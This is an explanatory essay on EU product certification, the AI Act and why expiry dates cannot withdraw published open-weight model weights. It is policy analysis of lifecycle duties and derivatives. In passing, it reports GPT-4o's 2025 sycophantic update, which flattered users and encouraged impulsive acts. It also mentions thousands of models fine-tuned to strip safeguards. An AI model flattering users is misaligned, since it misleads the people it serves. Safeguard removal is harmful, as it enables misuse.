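# Why certificate expiry cannot retire open-weight AI models

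## What expires, and what publishing the weights changes

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the file on their own computers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

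An independent body checks a product, such as a pacemaker or a piece of security software, against a set of requirements and issues a certificate, usually with an end date. After that date, the manufacturer must pass a new assessment or go without the certificate, which in some markets means that sales stop. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, uses the same arrangement. The arrangement relies on somebody being able to withdraw the product. The developer can do this if the model runs only on the developer's computers. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can, and every existing copy still works after the certificate expires.

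### Weights, open releases and derivatives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to a model. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, they can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or pay the developer to adapt it for them. In all these cases the weights stay where the developer put them. That changes at the next step, where users download the weights and run the model themselves, as they can with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1.

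People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that leaves users largely free, whereas most developers of open-weight models withhold their training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The difference hardly matters for expiry, because keeping a model running requires its weights but not its training data.

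People who download a model's weights can also change them, producing a new model called a derivative. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), merge it with another, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Much of this is useful, and Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. It also describes long supply chains in which successive parties modify a model and pass it on, often across borders. A certificate for the original would then describe a file that many eventual users never ran.

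### Certificates and why they have end dates

Conformity assessment means checking that a product, process or system meets set requirements. In certification, an independent body does the checking and, in the definition that ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) uses, gives written assurance of the result. Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces a more cautious definition from the ISO standard, which treats the document as a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated that the requirements are met. A note adds that this assurance does not by itself provide legal guarantees. Legal force has to come from some other rule, such as a ban on selling without a certificate. When ISO (2020) revised its conformity assessment vocabulary, it added "expiry" as a defined term.

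A certificate that was accurate when issued can go out of date because the product changes or because the requirements do. PSA Certified, a security scheme for chips and connected devices, names particular versions of hardware and software in its certificates, and in its *Certificate Validity* guidance it asks developers to analyse how any design change affects security. When the requirements change, renewal lets the assessor apply the current ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate for a high-risk AI system under the AI Act lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider can extend it only through a re-assessment.

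The third reason is that people learn more about the danger. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, limits its certificates for this reason. They used to have no end date, so buyers could not tell whether an old one still meant anything. Since June 2019 the member countries have limited them, by default to five years. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), the scheme's procedure on the matter, treats a certificate as "technically valid" only at the moment of issue, because nobody can predict new methods of attack. The five years are an administrative period, a compromise between what certifiers and businesses need, after which the certificate moves to an archive unless a re-assessment extends it. PSA Certified starts from the same premise, but its certificates never expire, and readers must judge for themselves how far their confidence should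 fall with time.

Published weights fit this pattern unevenly. The original file and faithful copies of it stay the same, but derivatives change constantly. People also keep learning what a model can do long after its release, because users find new ways to draw abilities out of it. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to the *Open-weight models* page of the research group Epoch AI. A certifier who had examined the model at release might well have missed this ability. The case for putting an expiry date on a certificate is therefore at least as good for an open-weight model as for a chip, but the difficulty is in what that date can achieve.

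### Who has to act when a certificate lapses

A certificate is a statement about a thing, so its expiry changes the standing of the statement without changing the thing itself. Expiry can therefore have a practical effect only through people, such as a manufacturer whom the law forbids to sell or a purchasing department whose rules require a valid certificate. The Common Criteria procedure acknowledges this, warning that a certificate's move to the archive does not show whether new customers can still buy the product.

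If a single company runs a model on its own machines, a regulator can stop its use with one order to that company. If the company has published the weights, everyone with a copy would have to stop using it. The developer does not know who these people are, and some live in countries where the certificate never had any force. A regulator can forbid each of them to continue, but no single order can stop them all because no party controls all the copies.

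Certifying toasters is considered worthwhile even though an expired certificate does not remove them from people's kitchens. Only a factory can make more toasters, so the supply ends when the manufacturer stops selling them, and the ones already in kitchens wear out. A file of weights does not wear out, and anyone who has it can make any number of perfect copies and supply them to others.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 that show the contrast. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt,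 the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could switch them all back without anyone installing anything, and no user could keep the faulty version.

In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Users of the sharing site Hugging Face have since downloaded them over 3 million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

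Expiry dates played no part in the GPT-4o reversal. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, although a few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A certificate based on those results would still have had years to run on the Sunday when the company found the problem. OpenAI could fix the problem because it controlled the only copies in use. A validity period adds a routine occasion to use that control, but it assumes that someone has it.

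The *International AI Safety Report* states clearly that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of existing copies of published weights. According to the report, removing a model from the big sharing sites still helps because it makes the model harder to find and puts a significant barrier in front of casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still get a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took the same view in July 2026. It wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the option of withdrawing the model. AISI also counted this permanence as a benefit, because users get a dependable base that the provider cannot change or deprecate (stop supporting or serving). A hospital that builds its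 software on an open-weight model may have chosen it for precisely this reason.

### Four things that can end

Talk of a model "expiring" runs together four different events.

Permission to supply is the right to sell a model, host it or give it away. A law can make this right depend on a valid certificate. When the certificate lapses, the developer has to take down its download page, and cloud companies have to drop the model from their catalogues. These are firms with addresses and lawyers, and most will comply. But the same lapse has to bind every private holder who might pass on a copy, and there the permission can end while the supply continues. (European law has its own terms, withdrawal and recall, for stopping further supply and for dealing with what users already have.)

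Permission to use is the right of a bank, a clinic or a government office to run the model. A law or a contract can end this too. This suits open weights because the rule applies to the user wherever the copy came from, even if the developer can't be reached or no longer exists. However, violations are hard to detect. A closed model's developer can see who is using it and for what, but Casper and colleagues note that no one can generally monitor open-weight models from a central point. A supervised bank will probably obey a rule against expired models, but someone running one on a private machine may never have heard of the certificate.

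The developer also has a duty to maintain the model by correcting faults, publishing updates and telling users about newly discovered dangers. If that duty lasts only as long as the certificate, or only as long as the developer chooses to support the model, expiry does end it. This is bad for public safety, because the developer knows the most about the model and is released from its duty while people are still using copies that nobody has to repair.

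A certificate's expiry does nothing to copies of the model's weights. Running the model means doing arithmetic on those weights, and no step depends on whether the certificate is still valid. Whether engineers could build a working end date into a model is a separate, technical question.

Expiry does not erase a closed model either, and the developer may keep the file for years. But the developer holds all the copies, so ending its permission is enough to end the use. Once the weights are published, other people hold copies too. A validity period can still govern permissions and duties, though how well it does so depends on who can be found, and it has no effect on the copies themselves.

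### How far open models trail closed ones

The permanence of published models matters because they are close behind the best closed models. The newest estimate puts the gap at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model; for Kimi it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is larger.

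Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The International AI Safety Report's February estimate of "less than one year" now looks too cautious.

The gap is somewhat wider for hacking skills, where the consequences of an irrevocable release are perhaps easiest to picture. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a slightly larger figure, using different tests and a newer open model. The two results are not comparable enough to show that the gap has started to widen again.

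The largest open models need expensive machines, which for now limits how many people can run them. This limit is temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

Validity periods in product law are very long compared with these numbers. A four-year certificate lasts about sixteen times as long as Raschka's 93 days. If recent trends continue, an ability that exists today only in closed models, where a developer can still withdraw it, will be in freely downloadable files well before the first renewal is due. This pace makes the misuse of old copies less of a concern, because anyone looking for a tool to misuse will usually prefer a newer open model to one whose certificate has lapsed. But it doesn't help a clinic or small firm that built something on the old model and still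 runs it.

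## European product certificates, from medical devices to high-risk AI

The AI Act's four- and five-year limits come from an older body of European law that governs lifts, toys, pressure equipment and heart valves. Before selling such a product in the EU, the manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements and put the CE mark on it. For riskier products, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must check the manufacturer's work and issue a certificate. The AI Act extends this scheme to software, including software built on an open-weight model.

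### Why the law looks at each unit

Most duties in this body of law begin when a company places a product on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The test applies to each unit separately. If a factory makes a thousand identical infusion pumps and supplies half of them before a new requirement takes effect, only the other half must meet that requirement.

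The expiry of a certificate works the same way. From the next day, the manufacturer may not place any more pumps on the market. Pumps already in hospitals stay lawful, and pumps that a wholesaler bought before the expiry and still has in stock usually do too. An authority needs a separate reason, such as a dangerous fault, to remove a pump from a hospital.

The European Commission explains these rules in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). According to the law firm Cooley (2022), a spare part that counts as a finished product must meet the law in force when the supplier places that part on the market, however old the machine it goes into. The 2022 edition also added a section on software. Cooley says it requires the manufacturer of the final product to foresee the risks of the software inside it when placing the product on the market, including security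 weaknesses that affect safety. Another firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, notes that under the guide, the person responsible for a substantially modified product takes on the duties of an original manufacturer, including the technical documentation and the CE mark.

The Blue Guide does not bind courts, and Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide* criticises the Commission for sometimes widening legal definitions while claiming to interpret them. This matters for downloads because a rule about individual units is hard to apply to software. A pump leaves the factory once, but a file can stay on a server for years while people copy it, and lawyers can argue over whether the supplier has made one supply or a separate supply with each download.

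### Medical devices and the expiries of 2024

When the EU replaced its medical device rules, thousands of certificates were set to run out together. Two directives from the early 1990s had governed most devices in Europe. Regulation 2017/745 replaced them with stricter rules on clinical evidence and the supervision of notified bodies, and capped certificates at five years. It began to apply on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directives could keep supplying their devices for a transitional period that was due to end on 26 May 2024.

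A further deadline, the sell-off date, applied to distributors. According to EUbusiness, distributors with old-style devices still in stock at the end of the transition could supply them only until May 2025. After that they would have had to take the remaining stock off their shelves, even though the manufacturer had lawfully placed it on the market.

The notified bodies could not issue new certificates fast enough. According to the law firm DLA Piper, 21,376 products held certificates that would expire by 26 May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to issue only about 7,000 new ones by then. Many smaller manufacturers were not ready either, and healthcare professionals were warning of imminent shortages.

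The Commission's plan, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), reached the Council on 11 January 2023. It was in force by 20 March, just over two months later, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2023/607*. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) extended old certificates past their printed expiry dates. Certificates qualified if they were issued on or after 25 May 2017 and were still valid on 26 May 2021. The new expiry date was 31 December 2027 for the highest-risk class of device and most implants in the class below, and 31 December 2028 for the rest.

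To use the extra time, a manufacturer had to keep the device compliant with the old directive and make no significant changes to its design or purpose. The device also could not pose an unacceptable risk to health. The manufacturer had until 26 May 2024 to put in place a quality management system that met the new Regulation and to apply for a new assessment of the device or its intended replacement. It had until 26 September 2024 to sign an agreement with a notified body.

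The law made many certificates valid again after they had expired. ANMDMR (2023), the Romanian regulator, explained that a certificate that had expired before 20 March 2023 counted as valid again if, before the expiry, the manufacturer had signed an agreement with a notified body for a new assessment. It also counted if a national authority had granted the device an exemption or ordered the manufacturer to go through the assessment. For example, a hip implant might have had a certificate that ran from June 2017 to June 2022, and its manufacturer might have signed such an agreement in May 2022. The certificate would have been invalid for nine months, become valid again in March 2023, and could then have remained valid until the end of 2027, ten and a half years after a notified body issued it.

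The European Union's 2023 law also abolished the sell-off date, so distributors now have no deadline for supplying stock that the manufacturer lawfully placed on the market. According to its preamble, the date was removed because throwing away safe devices would make the shortages worse.

Legislators moved the dates because hospitals would otherwise have gone without devices. A published model cannot run out, so a lapsed certificate would put less pressure on everyone. Unless the developer was selling something, it would have little reason to return quickly to the notified body.

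During the extension, the notified body that had issued the old certificate stayed responsible for surveillance of the devices until another one took over, and the 2017 Regulation's stricter rules on monitoring and incident reports applied from the start. This arrangement could be a useful precedent for an AI model that outlives its certificate, but it depended on manufacturers who still existed and wanted to keep selling. A developer that has given a model away and moved on to newer ones may not want anything that a regulator could withhold.

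### High-risk AI, where most systems need no certificate

The AI Act uses certificates in its rules on high-risk systems and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. A system is a model plus whatever else makes it usable, such as a user interface. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. If one of these laws requires outside assessment of a product, an AI system that is that product or a safety component of it is high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control.

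Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that supplies it under its own name. A file of weights alone, with no declared Annex III purpose, is not a high-risk system, so no notified body certifies it under these rules. The certificate goes to a system that contains the weights. Wernick and Meding (2025) point out in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the line between a model and a system is blurry. The Act's definition of an AI system is very broad and doesn't match how researchers use the term, and even a demonstration on a website can turn a model into a system.

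The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards were late and several national authorities were not yet in place. As with medical devices, though less severely, the legal deadlines were set to arrive before the assessors were ready.

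The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text of the Act and shows that only some provisions were postponed. Articles 43 and 44, which deal with assessments and certificates, have applied since August 2026. The Article 16 duty to put a system through an assessment before supplying it does not apply until the later dates, so in principle a certificate can be issued before anyone is required to hold one.

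Few providers of high-risk AI will need a certificate. Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas, and under Article 43 only the first, biometrics, can involve a notified body. In the other seven, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. The Commission can later bring in notified bodies for those areas.

Even a biometrics provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) or the Commission's substitute for them. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority does this instead.

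For Annex I products, the assessment follows the product's own law. The 2026 amendment makes clear that adding an AI safety component does not force a manufacturer to use a notified body if the product law lets it rely on harmonised standards instead. A manufacturer that takes this route must also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

A tool that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers therefore has no certificate and no expiry date. Its provider must keep the declaration up to date and assess the system again if it makes a substantial modification, but does not have to reassess it on a fixed schedule. Most high-risk systems likewise have no certificate that could lapse, whether or not they contain open-weight models.

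### How a certificate ends, and who must act

Where a notified body does issue a certificate, Article 44 does not limit how often the provider can renew it. According to the European Commission's page on the article, if the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

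A certificate can also be lost even when nothing is wrong with the system. If a notified body closes down, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided another notified body has agreed in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The second body must complete a full assessment within that time before issuing new certificates. Similar rules apply when a state withdraws a notified body's authorisation, though the period can sometimes be extended.

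Article 16 requires a provider to put a system through the right assessment before placing it on the market, so a provider who needs a certificate and no longer has a valid one must stop new supply. Article 44 does not state this consequence of expiry, and neither article requires existing users to switch anything off.

The Act has separate tools, withdrawal and recall, for systems that have already been supplied. Withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching more customers. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers (those who use it professionally), take it out of service or disable it. Under both definitions in Osborne Clarke's text, a measure counts because of its aim, whether or not it succeeds. A provider that asks every user to delete a downloaded system has arguably carried out a recall even if half of them ignore the request.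 Someone who runs the system at home for private purposes isn't a deployer, so the definition of recall doesn't refer to that copy.

Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think a system it supplied does not comply with the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities and any notified body that certified it.

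Authorities may also order the withdrawal or recall of a system that breaks the rules, normally within 15 working days, under Article 79. Article 82 lets them demand measures against a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

None of these powers depends on the certificate's end date. An authority can order a recall in the first month of a certificate, and a system whose certificate has expired can stay in use for years if nobody finds anything wrong with it. Article 79 requires the provider to take corrective action for the systems it has itself made available on the EU market. If someone who downloaded a system has passed a copy to another user, it is doubtful that this duty extends to that copy.

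### Systems that came first, and systems under open licences

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, high-risk systems that were on the market before the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt from those rules unless their design later changes significantly. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendment explains that the exemption applies by "type and model". If a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the rules begin to apply, it may keep supplying units of the same design without a certificate.

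This reverses the approach to the infusion pumps, where each unit had to meet the rules in force when it was supplied. The exemption for AI systems also has no general end date, whereas the extension for medical devices lets manufacturers keep supplying old designs only until a fixed date in 2027 or 2028. A provider that lawfully supplies a single copy of a biometric system on 1 December 2027 can keep distributing that version indefinitely without any assessment by a notified body, while a competitor that launches a day later may need a certificate and a renewal every four years.

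As an exception, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This includes much police and border technology.

Software does not wear out, so an exempt version can stay in circulation for as long as people find it useful. Substantially modifying a high-risk system brings it back under the rules, and whoever does so becomes its provider under Article 25 and must arrange a new assessment. Users who leave the file unchanged don't need one, so the rule gives people a reason to keep an old version rather than improve it.

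Open-source licences give less protection than many developers may assume. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The Act's bans on certain practices, which have included nudification tools since 2 December 2026, and some of its transparency duties also still apply. A free, fully open face-recognition system meant to pick people out of a crowd is therefore subject to the same rules as an expensive closed one. Many open-weight models would not obviously qualify for the exemption anyway, because their licences often restrict what users may do.

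Researchers who publish systems alongside their papers may also be covered by the Act. Wernick and Meding argue that its exemption for scientific research covers only putting a system into service, for instance within a laboratory or with a research partner. Uploading the system to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face may count as making it available on the market, which falls outside the exemption. This applies even if the system is free, because the definition includes free supply. The researcher's best defence is probably that the upload wasn't part of a commercial activity, though Wernick and Meding think it is unclear where research ends.

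### A certificate that lapses in December 2031

Suppose a company uses another developer's open-weight model to build a system that spots banned supporters in camera footage at football stadiums, in a country where the law permits this. The system is high-risk because it performs remote biometric identification. There are no suitable harmonised standards yet, so the company goes to a notified body, which certifies the system on 2 December 2027 for the maximum of four years. The company sells copies that stadiums run on their own machines. It does not renew the certificate, which has expired by 3 December 2031, although nobody has changed the system or found a fault in it.

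The company, as provider, must stop supplying the system to new customers in the EU. It must also take down its download page for them and ask its distributors to stop supplying them, at least if the law treats each copy as a separate unit. If it carries on, it could be fined, and Wernick and Meding put the maximum at €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. It does not have to recall the copies already in stadiums, but its other duties for them continue, including monitoring how the system performs, reporting serious incidents and correcting any breach of the Act that it discovers. It must also keep the technical documents available to the authorities for ten years after supply, which for the first copies means until December 2037, six years after the certificate expired.

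To resume sales, the company can ask the notified body for a re-assessment. If harmonised standards have appeared by 2031 and the system fully meets them, Article 43 lets the company carry out the assessment itself, and it no longer needs a certificate. In an emergency, for example to protect lives, a national authority could also authorise supply for a limited time while the assessment is under way. Under the Act, the company can't send existing customers a substantial modification without a new assessment, even if the modified system will only go to stadiums that already use it. It could usually send a small security fix, provided the fix doesn't affect compliance or change the system's purpose.

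A stadium that already uses the system may keep using it. As a deployer, it must follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the stadium has reason to think the system has become dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties are listed in Article 26, which does not require deployers to check whether a certificate is still valid. If the stadium's engineers substantially retrain the system, the stadium becomes a provider and needs a new assessment.

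It is less clear whether the stadium may install another copy at a second ground. The stadium has bought nothing new, but "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A cautious lawyer would probably ask for a valid assessment first.

Under the high-risk rules, the developer of the open-weight model does not have to do anything on 3 December 2031. The notified body certified the stadium system, not the model. The developer may leave the weights online, subject to any duties it has as the provider of a general-purpose model.

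Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how this requirement applies when a company downloads a model without contacting its developer, and a standard open licence may not be enough to meet it.

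If the same company or corporate group had developed both the model and the stadium system, the Commission's AI Office, which also supervises general-purpose models, would be responsible for any initial outside assessment of the system that the Act required. The office has had this role, with some exceptions, since the 2026 amendment, and it would entrust the work to a notified body. The certificate's lapse would still affect only the system.

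The certificate's expiry changes nothing for a stranger who downloads the model's weights on 3 December 2031, because the certificate never covered the bare weights. If the stranger experiments at home for private purposes, the Act places no deployer's duties on them. If they build their own crowd-scanning system and sell it in the EU, they become its provider and must put it through its own assessment. The same was true in 2028, when the stadium company's certificate was still valid, because that certificate would not have covered another provider's new system.

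### The mirror site

The hardest case is a stranger who downloads the complete stadium system from a mirror, another website where someone has posted a copy. Whether this counts as a new supply depends on what "product" means for software.

On one view, the product is the version. The company placed it on the market once, in December 2027, and every later download passes along something already there, as a shop does when it sells old stock. The wording partly supports this view, since placing on the market means the first time that a company makes "an AI system" available. But the expiry date would then barely limit the supply of downloaded software, because a provider could upload a system on the first day of its certificate and keep supplying the same file forever.

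On the other view, every copy is a unit, like an infusion pump, and each download after the expiry date needs a valid assessment. The 2026 amendment refers to "individual units" of an AI system, and the Act's list of technical documents includes downloads among the forms in which a provider may place a system on the market. Wernick and Meding likewise think that offering a download could in principle make the Act apply. This reading seems the better one for the provider's own download page, because it gives the validity period a practical effect. But that argument rests on the period's purpose, and the Act does not define a unit of software.

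Even the stricter reading may not cover the mirror. Supply counts only if it takes place on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that hosts the file as part of its business could well meet that test, but a hobbyist who keeps a free copy online probably would not. If the server is outside Europe, it is also unclear whether the supply takes place on the EU market.

If the Act covers the mirror's operator, the operator is most likely a distributor. Article 24 then requires it to check for a CE mark, a declaration of conformity and instructions for use. All of these could have come with the original files in 2027, and none of them has to show that the certificate has since expired. A distributor that knows about the expiry is in a weaker position, but its clearest duty to stop distributing the system arises when it has reason to think the system fails the Act's technical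 requirements. An expired certificate does not prove such a failure, because the file is unchanged since it passed in 2027 and the notified body has not reassessed it.

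## European duties on general-purpose models after publication

The stadium company needed a certificate because of its system's purpose. The open-weight model inside that system falls under a different chapter of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, and nobody issues certificates for those. Their providers instead have continuing duties, such as keeping documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing risks. These duties have no end date, so the question for a published model is what event ends them.

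The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official account of the duties that apply after a model is published. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

### Exemptions for open-source models

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside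 it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and therefore carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In either case, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

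A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires services with many users to get separate permission. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on applications that would seriously endanger the public.

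A licence that expired after four years would probably fail this test too, since the Commission accepts few other limits on use. A developer who copied a certificate's validity period into a licence could then have more paperwork than one who gave the model away permanently.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission confirms in its published answers about the guidelines that providers of such models must meet every obligation, even if the model is open source. The Commission justifies the exemptions partly by the transparency that open publication already provides. That transparency can be a reason to excuse a developer from writing documentation, but not from assessing and reducing a model's dangers, because publishing the model does neither.

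### How long a lifecycle lasts

Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's "lifecycle", and anyone required to keep documentation must keep it current for the same period. According to the European Commission, the lifecycle starts with the large training run that gives a model its general abilities. If the provider later fine-tunes or compresses the model, the law still treats the result as the same model throughout its "development, market availability, and use".

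The guidelines do not specify whose "use" counts in determining how long a model's lifecycle lasts, which matters a great deal for open weights. If anyone's use counts, the lifecycle of a published model lasts until the last person stops running it, and the developer has no way of knowing when that happens. On a narrower reading, only use that the provider supplies or controls would count, and the lifecycle might end when the provider takes down its download page.

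The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows providers one way to comply, gives some support to each reading. Independent experts drafted its chapter on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. The chapter's glossary defines the use of a model as use by the provider "or other actors", which favours the longer period. But it also limits post-market monitoring to the time before the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market.

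Suppose a developer takes down its download page in 2028 and a clinic keeps using its copy until 2035. Under the Code's glossary, monitoring could stop in 2028 if copies on other sites do not count as making the model available. Under the broad reading of the guidelines, risk assessment would continue until 2035. The longer period may prevail because signatories of the Code have agreed to interpret it in line with AI Office guidance, although it is hard to see how anyone could assess risks for seven years without monitoring.

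### Leaving the systemic-risk class

The Act defines the systemic-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to change over time. A model in the class in 2026 may be far behind the leading models by 2028, even though its weights have not changed.

A provider's ability to have its model removed from the class depends on how the model entered it. If the Commission designated the model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, the provider can request a reassessment after six months, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again after another six months. For a model designated on 1 March 2027, the provider could submit the first request on 1 September. If much stronger models had been released since the designation, that would presumably count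 as a new reason.

The provider of a model that crossed the 10²⁵ threshold has fewer arguments for ending its systemic-risk duties. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which is often before training begins. In the notification, it can argue that the model will not be among the most advanced, and the Commission compares the model with its rivals at that time. The provider cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with safeguards as still posing the risks they are meant to reduce. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider.

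The guidelines describe no later opportunity to contest the presumption of systemic risk for a model that was advanced at notification and has since fallen behind. The compute used to train a model never goes down, so the presumption remains unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the Act allows. A provider could argue that an outdated model no longer fits the legal definition, but a cautious one would want the Commission's agreement before it stopped carrying out the duties. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter foresaw part of this problem. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or create a quick way to contest the presumption.

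It is debatable whether the duties on an old model should ever end. Attackers will usually prefer a newer model, but an old one that could help with a dangerous task in 2026 can still do so in 2030, when cheaper hardware may let many more people run it.

If a fully open-source model left the class, the exemptions would also apply, so the provider could stop updating the technical documentation and stop informing the companies that build on the model. Its remaining duties, the copyright policy and the training summary, have little to do with safety.

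### Models from before August 2025

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the AI Office's full enforcement powers over these older models start on the same date. Older high-risk systems are treated less strictly, and most are exempt indefinitely if they were on the market before their rules applied and their design stays the same.

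The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to a model's entire lifecycle, with no exception for models that the developer no longer distributes. A company that published a model in 2023 and later stopped distributing it may therefore still have to write a copyright policy and a training summary, if people are using the model and that use counts as part of its lifecycle.

The Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if this cannot be done for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify these cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

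### Who answers for a modified model

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission considers them a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

This threshold is very high. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk in a model built from scratch. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

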